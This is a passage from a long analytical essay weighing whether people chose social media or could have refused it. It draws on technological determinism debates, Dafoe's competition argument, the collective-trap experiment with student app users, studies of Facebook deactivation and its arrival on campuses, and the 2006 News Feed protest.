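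A separate charge is that concern about social media is a moral panic. In 1954 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and worried publishers adopted a code that drove many crime and horror titles off the newsstands. Few people now think that comics were to blame. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for strong evidence about the next one, but they can't show whether it is false. The comics case also shows that public pressure could steer a medium, though the public arguably used that influence badly.

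This defense is in some tension with the appeal to Congress. If the Constitution would have stopped Congress from refusing social media, we can infer little about what voters wanted from the fact that Congress didn't refuse it. One could answer that a constitution is itself a collective choice to put certain decisions out of reach. Either way, Congress could have done a lot short of a ban. The Congressional Research Service judges that the First Amendment probably protects platforms less than Section 230 does, and a privacy law would not have required anyone to approve what people said. Free speech is a strong argument against a public veto, but a much weaker one against rules on data or on buying competitors.

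### What use has to show

Since the legislative record is mixed, the view that people chose social media depends mostly on how users behaved. Some of the best evidence that their behavior was a choice comes from the FTC's case against Meta. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. Facebook then increased friends' content by 20% in some feeds and reduced it by 20% in others, and the time people spent barely changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app. The judge concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

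Meta also asked people whether its apps were good for the world, and the scores fell over the years. The judge gave this little weight because the answers mostly followed news coverage of the company. That was sensible in a case about the quality of the apps and whether they competed with TikTok, but it is less clearly sensible here. A person can watch Reels every evening and think Instagram is bad for the world without contradicting herself, and whether it is bad for the world is closer to the question a voter would face.

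González-Bailón also notes that people want privacy but don't adjust their settings, and want to be well informed but don't pay for journalism. She says technology markets often misread people's priorities, though one could insist that this behavior reveals them. Defenders of the view that people chose have to show that use reflects what people want overall. That includes whether they would keep a platform if everyone else could give it up at the same time. Researchers have tried to measure this by putting a price on giving up a platform alone and on giving it up together with everyone else.

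## The view that no society could have refused

Saying that companies or the public decided assumes that somebody could have decided otherwise. Some people doubt this. They think that once phones and mobile data were cheap, something like Facebook was going to spread regardless of what anyone wanted, and that a country that tried to stay out would eventually have had to give in. If they are right, it makes little sense to blame Congress for never asking whether Americans wanted it. Scholars have argued over this kind of claim for decades, mostly about older technologies such as bicycles, power stations and guns.

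### Determinists and constructivists

The strongest versions of technological determinism date from the middle of the twentieth century. The American historian Lewis Mumford described "the Machine" as a force that drove society while people served it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about *la technique*, the search for the most efficient method in every part of life. He thought people still make choices, but under so much pressure to pick whatever works best that the result is hardly in doubt. For example, a bookkeeper who likes paper ledgers is free to keep them, but once her competitors use spreadsheets she will probably lose her clients.

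Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, counted the early Langdon Winner among these writers in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Winner does not quite fit. His 1977 book was called *Autonomous Technology*, but in it he worried about societies drifting from one unintended consequence to the next rather than following a fixed course. By 1986 he had rejected determinism outright.

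Later scholars objected that nobody ever sees "the Machine" do anything. When historians look closely at how a technology developed, they find people with interests and ideas making decisions. Social constructivism starts from this observation and holds that a technology's form and use result from the choices and conflicts of the people involved.

The constructivists' best-known example is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued that the steady improvement most people picture, from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to today's low, chain-driven machine, appears only in hindsight. At the time, people regarded several designs as serious rivals, including the Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and the Club Safety of 1885. Manufacturers produced some of these supposed dead ends commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette,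 which looks like an important step towards the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

To explain which designs survived, Pinch and Bijker looked at what the bicycle meant to different groups. For them, a fault counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because riding it took nerve. Women saw it as a machine that caught their skirts and threw them, and convention was against their riding it at all. In 1885 a magazine columnist told a young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Other people hated bicycles, and threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes the high-wheeler as two machines, the "Macho machine" of the young men and the "Unsafe machine" of the women. A manufacturer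 who listened only to the young men had little reason to make the wheel smaller.

Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, give the general conclusion that technical facts leave room for several designs, so whichever one wins, "it could have been different". They also criticize the social construction approach for neglecting social structure. Groups differ in money and standing, and a group with little of either may see a serious problem that no manufacturer bothers to fix.

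The bicycle study is good evidence that the form of a technology stays open for a while, but weaker evidence that the Victorians could have done without bicycles. Apart from the people who threw stones at cyclists, nearly everyone was arguing about which kind to have. One episode supports the determinists. The air-filled tire began as a remedy for vibration, and people at the racetrack laughed at it until riders who used it started to win, which more or less ended the argument.

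### Momentum and the Collingridge dilemma

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a position between the two camps. In his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, he treated a technology as a whole system, which for electricity included the banks and power companies as well as the generators. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that, in Hughes's account, a technology's course depends on social pressures and constraints as well as on what is technically possible.

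Hughes added the idea of technological momentum. As a system grows, people train for jobs in it, investors put money into it and towns grow up around it, so changing its direction becomes harder. The essay *Momentum* uses his work to argue that the course of technology is not fixed in advance, but that people are not free to make whatever they want either.

In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave cars as an example. Europeans drove small ones in the 1950s because gasoline was expensive and governments taxed engine size. Americans had neither reason to drive small cars, and they kept driving large ones designed for the cheap energy of the 1930s even after energy stopped being cheap. He called this the burden of technological history, meaning that people live with machines others designed for different circumstances. But he still held people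 responsible, and disliked talk of technology as something "out there" that acts on us.

If momentum builds over time, it is better to decide early. David Collingridge explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

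Facebook fits the dilemma fairly well. When it opened to the public in 2006, Congress could have regulated it with little disruption, but nobody knew that people would use it mainly to watch videos from strangers. By the time juries saw Meta's internal documents in 2026, billions of people were using its apps every day. Yet some concerns were visible early. Users protested against the News Feed in the year it appeared, and legislators could have written a privacy law without foreseeing TikTok.

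The dilemma also does not show that control is impossible. People can still decide early, when they may be badly informed, or late, when acting may be expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people could cheaply reverse if they turned out badly.

Dafoe suspects that scholars exaggerate how much early choices matter. Electric cars existed a century ago, and one can argue that they would have won with more investment. He thinks the costs and benefits in many such cases would have led to much the same path anyway.

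### How competition could remove the choice

Dafoe encountered the dispute as a doctoral student at Cornell. He wanted to explain long-run patterns in history, but people in his department, a prominent center of constructivism, told him that determinism was a straw man. In a 2015 paper and again in the interview, he argued that each side was right about what its methods allowed it to see.

Scholars who study one invention closely over a few years find choices and accidents, while those who compare societies over centuries find trends that seem not to depend on what anyone wanted. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. Farming spread across the world even though the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after people took it up. Farming is the stronger example, because it is hard to argue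 that people chose a change that left most of them worse off.

Dafoe compares the two groups to scientists who study waves. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others show that thrown rocks do. Then someone who has traveled widely reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others shouldn't dismiss this report just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon could move water, but they are right to ask for a mechanism.

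The mechanism Dafoe proposes is competition for wealth and military power. Historians have an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through". Suppose ten neighboring countries all dislike a new kind of factory, and nine refuse to build it. The tenth builds it, and its economy grows by 3% a year while the others grow by 1%. If they started level, after fifty years its economy is about 2.7 times the size of each neighbor's. It can now afford a much larger army, or buy up its neighbors' companies and land. However much the nine dislike factories, they can either build them too or become steadily weaker.

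He describes this as selection at several levels. A few friends can build or avoid whatever they like, limited only by their own tastes and culture. If they want their way of living to spread, they need resources, so they face economic competition. Over a long enough period, they also have to survive military competition. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above both, since a society that beats all its rivals can still fail if it cannot sustain itself.

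Dafoe argues that wars can have a large influence even though they are rare, because people anticipate them. A government can ask what a stronger rival might do to it and reform before a war starts, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the plane.

This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a country adopts a technology when no rival is threatening it, the theory's defenders can always say that its leaders had absorbed the threat. Dafoe acknowledges that others could attribute the same behavior to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

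Anticipation can also be mistaken. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was enough to start the American program, even though the Germans never made a sustained effort, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary notes in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026).

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, raised another difficulty. He argued that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, so it surely doesn't plan its cities or housing to prepare for invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot and that the world now has much more of a shared culture, though he thinks appeals to national security can still push a country into reform. His concession considerably weakens the case for applying the theory to the twenty-first century.

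### Tokugawa Japan and the British power stations

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted the pressures of military and economic competition, and found one in Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns took power in the early 1600s, when Japan had plenty of firearms, and ruled a feudal order with the samurai at the top. According to Dafoe, the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan also restricted contact with most of the outside world for about 200 years.

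In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan and demanded that it open to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails. He showed what his cannons could do to the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return for an answer in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, when Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Japan had been free to choose its own course as long as stronger countries left it alone, and Wiblin suggested that even this depended on its being an island.

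Dafoe went too far when he told 80,000 Hours that Japan had "lost the technology" of firearms. The historian David Howell has argued that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that damaged crops. Japan was also at peace for most of the period, so a fall in gunmaking may reflect a lack of wars as much as a decision to reject guns. Simple stories about firearms deserve some suspicion in general. *Guns and Government*, a comparative study of Europe and Japan, suggests that determinist accounts of gunpowder are popular partly because the alternatives are messier.

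This correction weakens Japan as an example of a society that refused a technology. It matters less for Dafoe's main point, because Perry's steamships would have been just as threatening however many old muskets there were in the villages. But Dafoe picked Japan because it was an unusually clear case, and says that few cases are clear. Elsewhere, people often copy richer or more powerful societies out of admiration, which is hard to distinguish from copying under pressure. Japan therefore shows that the mechanism can operate, but is little evidence of how often it does.

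His other case comes from Hughes. Large electrical systems spread slowly in Britain because the British valued their local governments, and the many small authorities were poorly suited to a network that crossed their boundaries. Anxious town councils blocked electrification for years. Britain therefore relied on small local power stations, which Dafoe describes as a good match for its decentralized idea of democracy. The stations eventually became too expensive, and a war forced a decision. Dafoe said in the interview that this was World War II, but his 2015 paper, following Hughes, names World War I. The earlier war fits the record better, since in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the national grid.

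I would not read the British case as one in which society had no choice. Nobody threatened to shell the coast.

Britain was willing to keep small, locally controlled stations for roughly forty years, nearly twice as long as Facebook has existed, even as competition made local control more expensive. Parliament then weighed the cost of small stations against their political advantages and changed its mind.

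### Whether talk of inevitability takes away choice

Constructivists object to determinism on political as well as historical grounds. If people keep hearing that a technology is inevitable, they may stop asking whether they want it, which helps make the prediction come true. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in determinism. He extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley idea that inventors should be free to launch products without prior approval.

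The history of the web gives this objection some support. Zachary writes that people in the 1990s assumed the web's spread and its benefits were inevitable. In the same years, Congress passed laws that, in his view, gave the main companies a free pass on taxes and liability. Legislators who think something is bound to happen have little reason to bargain over its terms. But Cox and Wyden drafted Section 230 to address a specific legal problem, so a belief in inevitability can't fully explain that law.

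Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of the resistance they will face. Sometimes an effort provokes an equal reaction and achieves nothing. He would rather people worked where the results can last. His example is the seat belt, which someone could in principle have developed before the car and had ready when cars began to spread.

Dafoe works for DeepMind, which may benefit if the public thinks AI is unstoppable, and that is a reason to examine his argument carefully. But he developed the theory as an academic, years before he joined the company, and it has an advantage over constructivism. In an essay from about 25 years ago that Zachary quotes, Winner accepted that constructivist methods were useful for reconstructing past choices, but called them "distinctly impotent" for present ones. With Dafoe's theory, we can check in each case who would gain power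 over a society that said no.

### What a country without Facebook would have lost

Almost nobody seems to have been in a position to take advantage of a country that refused social media. A country that refused electricity in 1920 would have had trouble running modern factories, and its neighbors could have exploited this. Without Facebook in 2010, relatives would have lost a convenient way to keep in touch, and shops a convenient way to find customers. People would have missed these things, but losing them would not have left the country vulnerable to foreign coercion, as Japan was when Commodore Perry arrived in 1853.

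Dafoe's argument therefore implies that social media should have been easier to refuse than most important technologies, though he does not draw this inference in the interview. It fits his later work with Ding. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) write that the most profound military effects of technological change arguably come from general-purpose technologies. A country could have refused social media and still kept its computers and phones.

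One reply is that network effects supplied the pressure instead, but that pressure falls on individuals whose friends have already joined. If a whole country stays off a platform, each person there loses far less by not using it, apart from contact with people abroad. Network effects therefore explain why one person may be unable to refuse much better than why a society would be.

A more serious reply is that if American regulators had held Facebook back in 2008, Americans might have joined a similar service run from another country, and the United States would have had the same problems with less control over them. TikTok's later success makes this believable. But a government can block a foreign app, as India did with TikTok. Many Indians turned to Instagram instead, but India had not tried to block every platform. In the United States, the main obstacles to a broader ban would have been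 the First Amendment and the anger of users, which are powerful constraints but domestic ones.

The foreign competition argument is stronger for the country where the companies are based. A large technology company attracts engineers and investors who may go on to build more important things. An American government that had stopped Facebook early might have given up some of that advantage to a rival. This gave the United States a reason to want successful platforms, but it gave much less reason to countries such as Portugal or New Zealand, which mostly use foreign-owned platforms. Even for the United States, it is an argument against destroying the industry, and it leaves room for rules on privacy or on buying competitors.

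Another argument for inevitability does not depend on rivalry between countries. Dafoe points out that some of the main ideas behind neural networks, the software behind modern AI, existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, so many people could experiment that someone was likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to social networks, since a few students could build one and Facebook had many early rivals. Someone would very probably have produced a popular one in the 2000s even if Zuckerberg had never built Facebook.

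That makes the invention close to inevitable, but it does not settle how far the service had to spread or on what terms. As with the bicycle, much was still undecided when it became clear that people wanted some version of it. Somebody had to decide how the service would make money, what it would show people and whether children could join.

Competition between companies did narrow some of these choices, as when Instagram copied TikTok, which is Dafoe's mechanism applied to firms. But firms compete under laws that a government can change for all of them at once. If every platform has to turn off autoplay for children, none of them loses users to a rival by complying. By contrast, no government could have set rules for both Japan and the United States in 1853.

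## Whether using a platform shows that people want it to exist

Someone who opens Instagram every day evidently prefers using it to being the only one of her friends without it, but she might still prefer that none of them had it, herself included. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured both preferences in money. Many of the American college students in the experiment wanted to be paid to give up an app alone, but would have paid to have everyone on campus lose it.

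### Putting a price on a free app

When a customer pays $4 for a coffee, we learn that it is worth at least $4 to her. Facebook's users pay nothing, so economists ask how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a few weeks. Because people could name any figure if nothing depended on their answer, many researchers use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964.

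Suppose a student would give up an app for a month in return for $50. She states her price, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than her stated price, she gets that amount and gives up the app for the month. If it is lower, she keeps the app and gets no money. She does best by stating her true price. If she says $80 and the computer draws $70, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says $20 and the computer draws $30, she has agreed to give up the app for less than the month is worth to her.

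In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues reported a median price of about $100 for Facebook. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, that study recruited people through Facebook ads, so its participants were probably more active than most. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell and colleagues used a broader sample of 19,923 American users and put the average value of a month's access at $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Over a year, each platform would be worth between $53 billion and $215 billion to its American users.

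These sums are large for free products, and they seem to support the view that people chose social media because they benefit from it, but the amounts depend on how researchers ask. Sunstein (2026) writes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop using it. He suggests that many users may think they are wasting their time. The gap could also arise because people are generally reluctant to give up what they already have, or to pay for something that used to be free. Either way, the amount people demand to quit is not a neutral measure of how much they like an app.

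A more basic problem is that all these prices are for one person leaving while everybody else stays. This problem would remain even if everyone gave the same figure for buying and selling.

### How someone can value an app that makes her worse off

Take a student whose friends have started to arrange everything on a new platform, and measure her well-being in dollars a month.

- If the platform did not exist, she would be at 0.
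- If it exists and she stays out, she is at −30, because she misses the arrangements.
- If she joins, she is at −10. She hears about the parties but loses a lot of evenings to scrolling.

She joins, because −10 is better than −30. If an economist asks how much she would need to be paid to quit alone, she answers $20, and the economist records that the platform benefits her by $20 a month. But she is $10 worse off than if it had never existed, and would pay up to $10 to have it disappear for everyone.

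Bursztyn and colleagues write this more generally. Let X be the share of other people who use the product, u(1, X) a person's well-being if she uses it too, and u(0, X) her well-being if she does not. They set u(0, 0), her well-being when nobody uses it, to zero. For a free product:

value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

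For the student, the first value is −10 − (−30) = 20 and the second is −10. She is in a product market trap, which means that the first value is positive and the second is negative. This can happen only if u(0, X) is below zero, meaning that other people's use hurts those who stay out. Most products don't hurt people who don't use them. A person who never drinks coffee is no worse off because her neighbors do, so for coffee the two values are the same and the usual method works. But in the town that lost its buses, each new car made life a little worse for the households that still relied on the bus.

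The trap comes from the harm a product does to people who don't use it, and it can catch someone who is perfectly rational and has no trouble with self-control. A network effect alone is not enough to create one. Telephones have a strong network effect, and everyone may still be glad that they exist.

The theory also implies that new accounts become weaker evidence that people want a platform to exist as it grows. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that the earliest members will mostly be people who really benefit, since people lose little by staying out when few others have joined. Later members are more likely to have joined because staying out had become unpleasant. If that is right, the people who asked to join Facebook in 2006 are better evidence that the public wanted it than the hundreds of millions who signed up once their friends were there.

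### Three questions for students

To find out whether real users were in this position, Bursztyn, Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth recruited students from 365 American universities in the summer of 2023. They asked some about TikTok, some about Instagram and some about map apps such as Google Maps. They excluded some students, such as those who failed attention checks. The main sample then included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 map users, along with students who did not use TikTok or Instagram.

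The researchers used a version of the random-offer procedure in which each student chose between keeping the app and giving it up for a stated sum, instead of naming a price. Each answer determined the next sum, until the researchers had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. Users answered three questions, each about going four weeks without the app.

The first was about quitting alone. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to quit for money, and most were expected to agree. For the third, they told students that one of them, picked at random, would decide whether all the participants on campus kept or lost the app. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss, so the student who decided would not need to worry about them. If a student wanted the shutdown, the researchers offered her money to leave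 the app running instead. A student who turned down $40 was in effect willing to pay at least $40 for the shutdown.

The table gives users' average values. A minus sign means that the average user would pay to be without the app.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Quitting after others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
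| Everyone quitting together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

About 90% of TikTok and Instagram users wanted to be paid to quit if other users stayed. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred a campus without the app. Map users, on average, wanted to keep their apps under all three conditions.

Non-users disliked the platforms even more. Those without TikTok would have paid an average of $65 to remove it from campus, and 83% would have paid something. For Instagram, the average was $39 and the share was 56%, but only 25 non-users answered, so 56% is 14 people. Arguments that infer what people want from their use of an app leave out the opinions of non-users, who would still have a vote in a collective choice.

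If each university had held a vote on a four-week shutdown and students had voted in line with their prices, 71% of users and non-users combined would have voted to shut down TikTok. For Instagram, the figure would have been 47%, just short of a majority.

The second row of the table shows that the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to quit even after the researchers had asked everyone else to. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a few remaining users might enjoy being the ones who know about the latest trends. Whatever the reason, if students on a campus promised one another to give up TikTok, they would probably drift back, although many of them would be sorry that everyone had. To escape the trap, they would need a rule that bound them.

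### How far the students' answers can be trusted

The participants were about 21 on average, and 72% of the users were women, so they were not typical users. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that older adults may have less fear of missing out and use the platforms more for information and entertainment. For example, a 60-year-old man who uses Facebook to follow a local history group may not feel pressured by other people having accounts.

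Only 46% of the students who used Instagram agreed to take part, since it meant handing over their account names and possibly quitting the platform. Of those who agreed and stayed in the main sample, 57% said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighted by the size of each group, the average is about 47%, which is still high but no longer a majority.

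The campus-wide shutdown was also rather unlikely. It required recruiting two thirds of a university's students, but the survey company's panel covered an average of only 7% of undergraduates at the universities in the sample. Participants did not know this and put the chance of success at 45%. No shutdown ever took place, and Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their instructions may have come close to deception. Even if recruitment succeeded, any one student had only a tiny chance of being chosen to decide. Students could therefore express disapproval of TikTok with almost no expected consequences for themselves. But those who thought the shutdown more likely were no less negative about the platforms, which is some evidence that people were not merely making a gesture.

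Instagram's average of −$6 is weak evidence because the 235 users' answers varied widely, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$20 to +$7. The median user valued Instagram's existence at +$10. TikTok's average is clearly below zero, with an interval of about −$34 to −$14.

The average value of the map apps fell by $32 when the question changed from quitting alone to everyone quitting. Few people feel left out because they lack a map app, so something else must have caused most of that fall. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest it may have been a dislike of big technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. It may instead have been the way they asked the question. If the same influences lowered the answers about social media by $32, the true averages would be about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram.

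That correction is probably too harsh. A student who hates seeing everyone on their phones has a reason to want TikTok gone, and her answer should count. Values also fell by $21 more for Instagram than for maps, and by $47 more for TikTok. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the platforms harm people who stay off them in a way that maps do not, but it leaves some doubt about whether the average student would be better off without the platforms.

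A separate survey question adds to the doubt about TikTok. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60% had placed a negative value on four weeks of TikTok. People might welcome a month without TikTok, as they might a month without alcohol, but not want to abolish it. That explanation doesn't fit Instagram, where more users preferred a world without the app (57%) than placed a negative value on it (46%). Among all respondents, 57% preferred a world without TikTok, which implies that about five in six non-users did.

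The researchers also asked people who wanted a platform gone why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, at 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. For TikTok, however, 33% mentioned addiction, which differs from social pressure because it could keep someone on the app even if none of their friends used it. When asked how they would feel about being the only one to leave, 35% of the TikTok users who wanted it gone mentioned missing out, but 33% said they wouldn't much mind. Those who really wouldn't mind are not in a product market trap, even though they want TikTok gone.

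People may also readily say they wish a popular product didn't exist. In a smaller survey by the same team, 44% of people who owned luxury brands said they would prefer a world without those brands. Either such traps are common, or asking hypothetical questions makes them seem more common than they are.

No other team has yet replicated the student experiment, as WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) notes in its discussion of Sunstein's chapter. (That discussion gives users' average payments to remove the platforms as $28 and $10, figures from an October 2023 draft; the published ones are $24 and $6.) Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea. An independent replication would be much stronger evidence than another paper from the same group.

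Despite these doubts, the experiment seriously weakens the argument that people must want a platform to exist because they use it. Aral and colleagues assumed that a person who leaves is no worse off than if the platform did not exist, so the total values they calculated are affected too. But a student who pays to avoid being left out has not shown that she would vote to abolish the platform. About half the Instagram users in the experiment wanted to keep it even when everyone could leave together.

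### When one person quits

Prices show what people expect to gain or lose by quitting. Researchers can also pay people to quit and see how they feel afterwards. In several early trials of one to 12 weeks, people reported somewhat better well-being when they used social media less.

The largest such study, run in partnership with Meta before the 2020 US election, had more than 35,000 participants. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink et al., 2025) compares people who quit one of the platforms for six weeks with people who quit for only the first week. Quitting for longer improved a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

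A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, so these are small changes. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that they are equivalent to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the benefit at 15% to 22% of that from an average psychological intervention. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of effects they had tested (Reason, 2025). The election may have made Facebook unusually unpleasant, and people dropped out of the groups at different rates, as Northeastern University notes in a separate article.

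Smaller studies sometimes report much larger benefits. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults who gave up social media for a week had 24.8% lower depression scores and 16.1% lower anxiety scores. But the 295 participants chose to take the break, and people who expect a break to help may feel better partly for that reason.

These trials fit the idea of a trap less well than expected. The student in the worked example falls from −10 to −30 if she quits alone, whereas people who quit alone in the trials felt slightly better. A missed invitation may matter to her without changing her depression score. She may also overestimate what she would miss, which Bursztyn and colleagues don't rule out. In that case, some people could escape the trap simply by trying life without the platform. The trials can't show how many, because they often exclude people who would demand a lot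 of money to quit, and leaving may be worst for them.

The trials are also a poor test of how social media has affected a whole society. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that critics of the platforms are making a claim about what happens when everyone joins, not when one person quits for a few weeks. A teenager who leaves Instagram still has friends who spend lunch looking at it, and her school may still announce events there. If years of use have taught her to compare herself with other people, three weeks off may not break the habit. Small effects in these trials are therefore compatible with large effects from mass adoption, but they aren't evidence of them.

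### When Facebook reached a whole campus

Facebook's expansion from campus to campus between 2004 and 2006 came closer to the right kind of experiment, because many students at each college joined quickly. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a long-running national survey of students' health.

The method compares changes in mental health between colleges. Suppose a score for poor mental health rises from 10 to 13 at a college that has just received Facebook, and from 8 to 10 over the same period at one that doesn't have it yet. The second college's 2-point rise is the estimate of how much the first college's score would have risen without Facebook, so the remaining 1 point is the estimated effect of Facebook. This estimate is accurate only if both scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

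Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at a college raised their index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by 2 percentage points from 25%. The estimate covers all students at a college, including those who never opened an account, so it includes harm to non-users, which trials in which individuals quit leave out.

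The results suggest that students were comparing themselves with others. Effects were larger for those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who could now see the parties they had missed. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. This makes sense if they were looking at photographs of parties.

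Dean Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, takes the study seriously but is not convinced. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), he points out that Facebook went to Harvard and other elite universities first and to many community colleges last. Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. Groups that differed that much at the start may well have been changing at different rates too. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with no effect. Leaving out the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant.

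Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could understate the effect, because those students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability is another reason to doubt that the groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. I think Eckles has the stronger argument, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain and does not show that it was zero.

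The estimate is somewhat larger than the two from the pre-election study of people who quit alone, as we would expect if Felton is right. But the one-week detox study reported much larger effects than either, so the comparison is weak evidence. The studies also measured different things in different groups, and the Facebook of 2004 had no feed of posts. Braghieri and colleagues also warn that harm to mental health does not mean social media is bad for people overall, since it makes it easier to keep in touch with distant friends and family. A student might accept a slightly higher risk of depression in return, and we can't tell from a study of her symptoms whether she would.

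### A test that could settle it

More trials of individual quitters, however large, will not show whether people want a platform to exist. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, by Robertson, Barrie and colleagues, describes a planned trial in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries will cut their use for two weeks. It should show whether findings from rich countries hold elsewhere. But two weeks is short, and most of the participants' friends will presumably keep using social media as before.

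Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups at random. For example, researchers could recruit 100 colleges and randomly assign half of them to go without TikTok and Instagram for an academic year. They would follow every student, including those who had never used either app, and compare the two groups of colleges. They would also ask students for their prices before the shutdown and again at the end, when students would know from experience what they were pricing.

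The trial could end with a binding vote, at each college that had gone without the apps, on whether to bring them back for the following year. If large majorities voted to restore them, the view that people chose social media would be much stronger than it is now, even if students' mental health had improved during the year. If most voted to stay off, it would be hard to argue that their earlier use had shown what they wanted. A close vote, or opposite results for the two apps, would suggest that neither view is right about social media in general.

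Such a trial would be expensive, and adults could refuse to comply. It would also not fully reproduce a world without the platforms, since students would still have friends at other colleges and live in a culture that had adapted to social media. Smaller groups, such as sports teams or a single year at a school, would be easier to organize and make the shutdown more believable, but more of their members' friends would be outside the group. A national age limit on accounts would cover nearly all of a teenager's friends at once, but there would be no randomly chosen comparison group.

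## What happened when users and governments tried to decide during the growth years

No college has yet held a binding vote on whether to keep TikTok or Instagram. But while Facebook was growing, its users organized protests and voted on its rules, and several governments had to decide whether to allow what it wanted to do. In most of these episodes somebody tried to stop the company, so they are a fairly direct test of whether anyone could.

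### Two protests with different results

In September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, a list on each user's home page of what their friends had just done on the site, such as adding a friend or changing their relationship status. Until then, people had to visit a friend's page to find this out. A Northwestern University student started a protest group that had more than 745,000 members within 72 hours, Time reported. That was about 9% of Facebook's student users, who numbered a little over 8 million according to *The Great Facebook Revolt of 2006* (Weigel, 2006). Some members planned to demonstrate at the company's headquarters, according to *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* (Schneier, 2006).

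Zuckerberg first defended the feature, but that Friday he wrote, "We really messed this one up." Facebook kept the feed but let users stop it from announcing certain things, such as a new friend or a comment on a photo. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* points out that the same information stayed on their profiles for anyone who looked.

Facebook's page views had been flat all year but rose by more than 40% in a month after the feed launched, according to Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* (2006). Palladium's *Facebook’s Political Problems Are Inherent to Centralized Social Media* describes how the company ignored what users said and looked at what they did, which was use the feed a lot. Users had even organized the protest with it.

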